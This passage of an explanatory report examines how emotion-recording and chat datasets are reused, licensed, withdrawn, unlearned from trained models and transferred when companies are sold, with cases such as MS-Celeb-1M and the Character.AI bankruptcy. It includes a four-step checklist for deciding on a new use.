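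Avatars are further from the purpose described in the introduction. Meta and NVIDIA have both used the recordings to train models that generate speech or movement. A model trained on thousands of people probably won't look or sound like any one of them, so the risk to each participant is smaller than if someone had cloned their voice. But participants can object to the purpose even if they don't fear being copied, as some xAI employees did when their expressions were used for a sexualised character.

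Newer software can also extract information that participants did not know they were giving. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu et al., 2026) describes models that recover a person's heart rate and pulse from tiny changes of skin colour in ordinary video of the face. A debater who agreed to be filmed but refused a heart sensor may therefore have supplied heart data anyway. Compression and poor lighting would spoil many attempts, but a well-lit studio recording is well suited to this method.

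Health uses surprise participants less when the team plans for them. *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change* (2025) presents recordings of people who feel ambivalent about something, labelled to train software that could support behaviour change in clinics or through virtual trainers. Participants read a full consent form and watched a short video summarising it. They then received a copy of the form by email, with their choices about data use and the team's contact details. Part of the dataset has since been used in public competitions in 2025 and 2026. A participant who is uneasy about a later use can check what they agreed to and contact the team, which few people in older datasets can do.

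A health dataset collected for a sensible purpose can have a harmful second use. An insurer could train software on the recordings to identify customers who seem likely to abandon a treatment, then charge them more. The participants would not be harmed themselves, but they may still care that their hesitation was used to train the software.

Lie detection draws on old experiments in much the same way. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (2026) describes an effort to collect datasets of what people said or wrote when lying and when telling the truth. The researchers identified 134 datasets and could download 46 of them. They emailed the 82 authors responsible for the other 88 and sent a reminder two weeks later. Eleven replied, and three of them provided data. Four others said the data no longer existed, and three said restrictions prevented them from sharing it.

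The archive's makers therefore obtained 46 of their 49 datasets without asking anyone. That is how open data should work, and it lets researchers test lie detection on far more people than one laboratory could recruit. It also means that in most cases nobody compared the new purpose with the consent form unless the archive's team did. Since 71 of the 82 authors didn't answer another researcher, few of them are likely to track down the participants they tested years ago.

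Models trained on recordings can end up in commercial products even if the dataset's licence forbids commercial use. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about ten million face photographs that Microsoft collected from the web and released for non-commercial research only. They found 21 public code repositories offering models trained on it. Three kept the non-commercial restriction, and 18 had licences that allow commercial use.

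The people who maintain such software were unsure of the rules. A representative of the machine-learning framework PyTorch suggested that a trained model may be far enough removed from the data for commercial use, but could give no official answer. Peng and colleagues call their evidence anecdotal and take no view on whether such use is legal. They advise dataset makers to state whether a restriction on the data also covers models trained on it. For emotion recordings, the access agreement should state this in one sentence that matches what participants agreed to.

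### Checking a new use

A team that wants to reuse a recording can check four things before downloading the files. The checks take an afternoon if the documents are available.

1. **The form's wording.** Read what participants agreed to, then ask whether someone who had read only that would expect the new use.
2. **The licence or agreement.** Check that it allows the purpose, the people involved and any models that the team plans to release.
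3. **The risk to participants.** Work out what the new use could reveal about a recognisable person that the dataset does not already contain.
4. **The chance of asking again.** Find out whether the dataset's maker can still reach participants.

egoEMOTION, the ETH Zurich dataset of 43 people who watched films and did everyday activities, makes a good example because its terms are clear. Jammot and colleagues report that participants agreed to be recorded for a dataset intended for research. Suppose that a university laboratory has two projects in mind. In the first, it would train software to recognise amusement from eye movements. In the second, it would run existing software that scores each participant for signs of depression, and compare the scores with their answers to the personality questionnaire.

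| Check | Recognising amusement | Scoring participants for depression |
|---|---|---|
| Form's wording | Research on the emotions that participants knew they were rating | Research, but on an illness that they had no reason to expect |
| Agreement | Open to permanent academic staff who sign it | The same, unless its conditions exclude health research |
| Risk to participants | Little beyond what they reported themselves | New and possibly false health information about 43 identifiable people |
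| Asking again | Unnecessary | Practical for 43 people if ETH Zurich kept their addresses |
| Decision | Go ahead | Ask ETH Zurich to contact participants, or use another dataset |

The word "research" in the form covers both projects, and the agreement may well allow both, so a laboratory that checked only the paperwork would treat them alike. The second project might be valuable, and many participants might agree to it, but it is riskier because someone whose score leaked could be harmed by a diagnosis that no doctor had made. The form would not allow the laboratory to use the recordings to build advertising software, which is one of the misuses that the access rules are meant to prevent.

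A good result on one check should not cancel a bad result on another. A permissive licence can't make up for a consent form that describes a different purpose, because the participants did not write the licence. If the form fits the new use and the risk is no higher than before, the team can proceed under the licence. If the use would surprise participants or expose them to a new risk, the team should ask them. If it can't reach them, it should look for another dataset or use measurements that don't identify anyone.

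Many consent forms, including the one for Seamless Interaction, are not public. A team should request the blank form and, if it can't get one, assume that participants consented only to the original study. This rule will block some harmless research, but it also gives dataset makers a reason to publish their forms, since other teams would pass over datasets without one. Published footage has no consent form, so whether to reuse it depends on the risk and on whether the team can message the speaker.

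Researchers who want the data are poor judges of what participants would expect. They could describe the new use to ten people similar to the participants and ask whether they would have expected it. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) recommends looking beyond the problems that a dataset's creators listed, because consent issues can arise from the new use or emerge after the release. A team that checked a dataset three years ago should therefore check it again before using it in another project.

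### When a dataset's makers withdraw it

Creators sometimes take down a whole dataset after criticism. Peng and colleagues studied two such cases. DukeMTMC contained videos of people on the Duke University campus and was made to test software that follows people from one camera to the next. Its creators removed it in 2019, and Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M the same year, after an investigation raised concerns about how researchers had collected and used such images.

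Both datasets stayed in use. Peng and colleagues found the original MS-Celeb-1M on two file-sharing and archive sites, along with five derived datasets that contained its photographs. They found no copy of the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets contained its images. In a sample of about a fifth of the papers that cited the datasets or their derivatives, they counted 73 uses of DukeMTMC and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M in papers published in 2020. If the other papers were similar, the totals for that year would be about 365 and 270. These counts leave out use by private companies and others who do not publish.

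Peng and colleagues identified 41 datasets derived from these two datasets and a third collection of faces. Of these, 21 made new applications possible and seven added labels, such as gender, race or "attractiveness". One added digital masks to the faces so that developers could train software to recognise people wearing masks. Someone could likewise add a depression score or an estimate of honesty to each clip in an emotion dataset and share the result under a new name.

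The makers contributed to the problem by explaining little when they withdrew the datasets. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over", which gives nobody a reason to stop using a copy. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the ethics board's rules, but not on the dataset's official page, which stopped working. The licence for MS-Celeb-1M forbade people to pass the dataset on, but it disappeared with the website, so people who later found a copy could not read the terms. According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), three of six well-known withdrawals came without a stated reason, and there is no standard procedure for announcing a withdrawal.

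Some researchers knowingly kept using the data. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) tested whether face recognition works better on people whose photographs were in the training data. The team used a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M that a group at Imperial College London had offered for a competition after Microsoft took down the original. They wanted a realistic model, and their question served the people in the photographs. But even research done for good reasons like these keeps copies of the data in circulation.

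Seven years after MS-Celeb-1M was withdrawn, researchers are still using its photographs in new projects. Wei and colleagues built a benchmark for software that disguises faces, drawing on about 70 million images from four collections, including MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. The final benchmark contains 99,928 images of 2,069 people. Testing privacy tools is among the better uses of the photographs, but most of the people in them have probably never heard of the benchmark.

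Emotion research seems to have no equally well-documented withdrawal. The nearest case is CMU-MOSEAS, a 2020 collection of emotional speech in Spanish, Portuguese, German and French by some of the people behind CMU-MOSEI. In 2024, Bujnowski and colleagues described it as inaccessible but gave no reason, and the cause may only be a broken link. A laboratory with an old copy could not tell whether it should delete the files, so a dataset's page should stay online with a short notice after the data are removed.

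Recent projects that film people have planned from the start for participants who withdraw. *HABIT* (2026) is a dataset of people working near robots. If a participant withdraws before the public release, its makers delete the participant's video, everything derived from it and the backups. After the release, they remove the person from every copy they control within fourteen business days, and from their own training data.

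In *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of real and faked videos in several languages, a participant's withdrawal also covers every fake made with their face or voice. Its makers tell recipients about each withdrawal and require them to delete the files, as Sony does for FHIBE. An emotion dataset needs an equivalent rule for transcripts, face measurements and clips with replaced faces, because these are the files that other teams are most likely to copy into their own datasets.

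Reusing a dataset can easily undermine a promise to let participants withdraw. *RLDF* (2026), a set of partly altered faces, is built from an earlier dataset called FaceForensics++. According to its documentation, if someone withdraws from the earlier dataset, the matching items in RLDF must also be removed, but old versions will remain available so that other researchers can repeat published results. Both aims are reasonable, but a withdrawn face would still be available in the old versions. The makers could keep a list of the files in each old version and delete the withdrawn images.

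### What deletion does to a trained model

Deleting a recording does not remove what models have already learned from it. *NEVIS'22* (2022), a series of 100 image-recognition tasks for systems that learn continuously, promises to remove any dataset whose creators later withdraw it, but leaves open how to remove what a system has already learned from that dataset. Researchers call this machine unlearning, and there is still no method that does it both reliably and with little computation for a large model.

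How much this reuse matters depends on the model and the number of people in the data. A program that sorts voices into four emotions can't play anyone's voice back, and if it was trained on 4,000 people, each contributed about 0.025% of the data. With IEMOCAP's ten speakers, each contributes 10%. A model that generates speech is more worrying because it may be able to imitate people in its training data. In some cases, an outsider can also test whether a particular person's recording was in the training data. If the dataset consisted of patients, this would reveal that the person was a patient.

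Retraining a model without a participant's data takes a lot of computation, but a developer who plans ahead can reduce this. In a method called SISA, published in 2021, the developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a small model on each part and combines their answers. When someone withdraws, only the model trained on their part needs retraining. With 4,000 participants in 20 equal parts, one withdrawal means retraining on the data of 199 people. For recorded conversations, both partners should be in the same part.

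Retraining only the affected parts saves less work as withdrawals add up. If the data is split into S parts and n people withdraw at random, the expected number of parts to retrain is S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ⁿ). For 20 parts and ten withdrawals, that is about eight parts, or 40% of the data. A developer can save work by collecting requests and retraining once a month, but people who withdraw then have to wait. The model for each part also learns from fewer people, so the combined system may be less accurate, especially for rare emotions such as fear.

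Other methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. They are much faster than retraining, but it is hard to prove that they have worked. In 2024, researchers experimenting on language models found that a little further training could bring back information that such methods had seemed to remove. A developer can also block an unwanted output, for instance by refusing to generate a withdrawn volunteer's voice. This may prevent the harm the volunteer fears most, but the recording still influences the model, and the block works only in software the developer controls.

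A regulator can order a company to delete a whole model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models developed with users' photographs, after finding that it had misled users about face recognition. Deleting a model removes everyone's contribution at once, and the risk of such an order gives companies a reason to get consent right before training. The order can't remove copies that other people have already downloaded, such as those from the 21 repositories that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

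A consent form should promise to remove a person's influence from existing models only if the team has agreed to retrain them and set aside the money to do so.

### When the holder changes hands

Participants agree to let a particular organisation hold their recordings, but it may later sell its data or be sold itself, and they may have little say in the matter. For example, Character.AI, whose users have long and often intimate conversations with chatbots, entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and offered its platform for sale. Its data are mainly chats, but the same concern applies to them as to emotion recordings, since many users had treated the chatbots as friends or therapists.

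The company had given users inconsistent assurances about sharing their chats. According to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office told the court that a Character.AI chatbot had assured users that it would share nothing "without your explicit permission". The office called the written privacy policy "ambiguous" and said it suggested that the company could sell at least some chats.

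In November the company chose an opening bidder, the newly formed firm Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which offered $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the deal depended on a court order allowing the chats to move without asking users for consent again. The agreement's privacy promises would end when the sale closed, so any lasting protection for users would have to come from the judge.

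The attorneys general of 42 states and territories objected to a bankrupt chatbot startup's plan to sell user data. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that they told the court the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The judge also made the company reveal that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind the bidder. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), citing North Carolina's attorney general, reports that the court has ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data.

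Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, the company announced on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). User information will move with the platform so that people keep their accounts and chat histories, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not. The sale still needs court approval, with a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close it around the end of the month.

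The company stresses that it is not selling the chats to a data buyer. Selling the service is different, because most users would rather keep their account under a new owner than lose it, and a buyer who runs it has a reason to keep its customers. But the new owner will hold the same chats and have different investors and plans. The protection for children also depends on Character.AI knowing which users are children, so the account of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult would move with everyone else's.

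Smart Eye, a Swedish company whose eye-tracking systems monitor drivers, bought Affectiva in 2021. Ten years earlier, people who watched Super Bowl advertisements for Affectiva's study had decided whether to share their webcam videos beyond MIT and the company. They could not have known that a supplier to car makers would later own Affectiva. When a buyer takes over a whole company, the company normally keeps its files, so there is no separate transfer that might prompt a new request for consent. It is unclear whether Smart Eye has used the webcam videos.

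In January 2026, Google DeepMind hired Hume AI's founder, Alan Cowen, and several of its engineers, and licensed some of its technology. Hume AI continued to operate and released Hume-DaiKon to competition entrants that April, so it evidently still held those recordings. It is unclear whether the licence gave Google any recordings or models trained on them. Even if Hume AI fully answered a participant's deletion request about its own files, the participant might not know what a licensee had learned from the recordings.

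Participants can't veto a takeover, but a team can limit how it affects the use of their recordings. The consent form can restrict any later owner to the purposes it names, and the company can promise to write to participants before a sale and delete the recordings of those who object. A bankruptcy court might still set such promises aside to pay creditors. The recordings would stay out of the sale if a university or repository held the master copy and the company had only a licence to use it.
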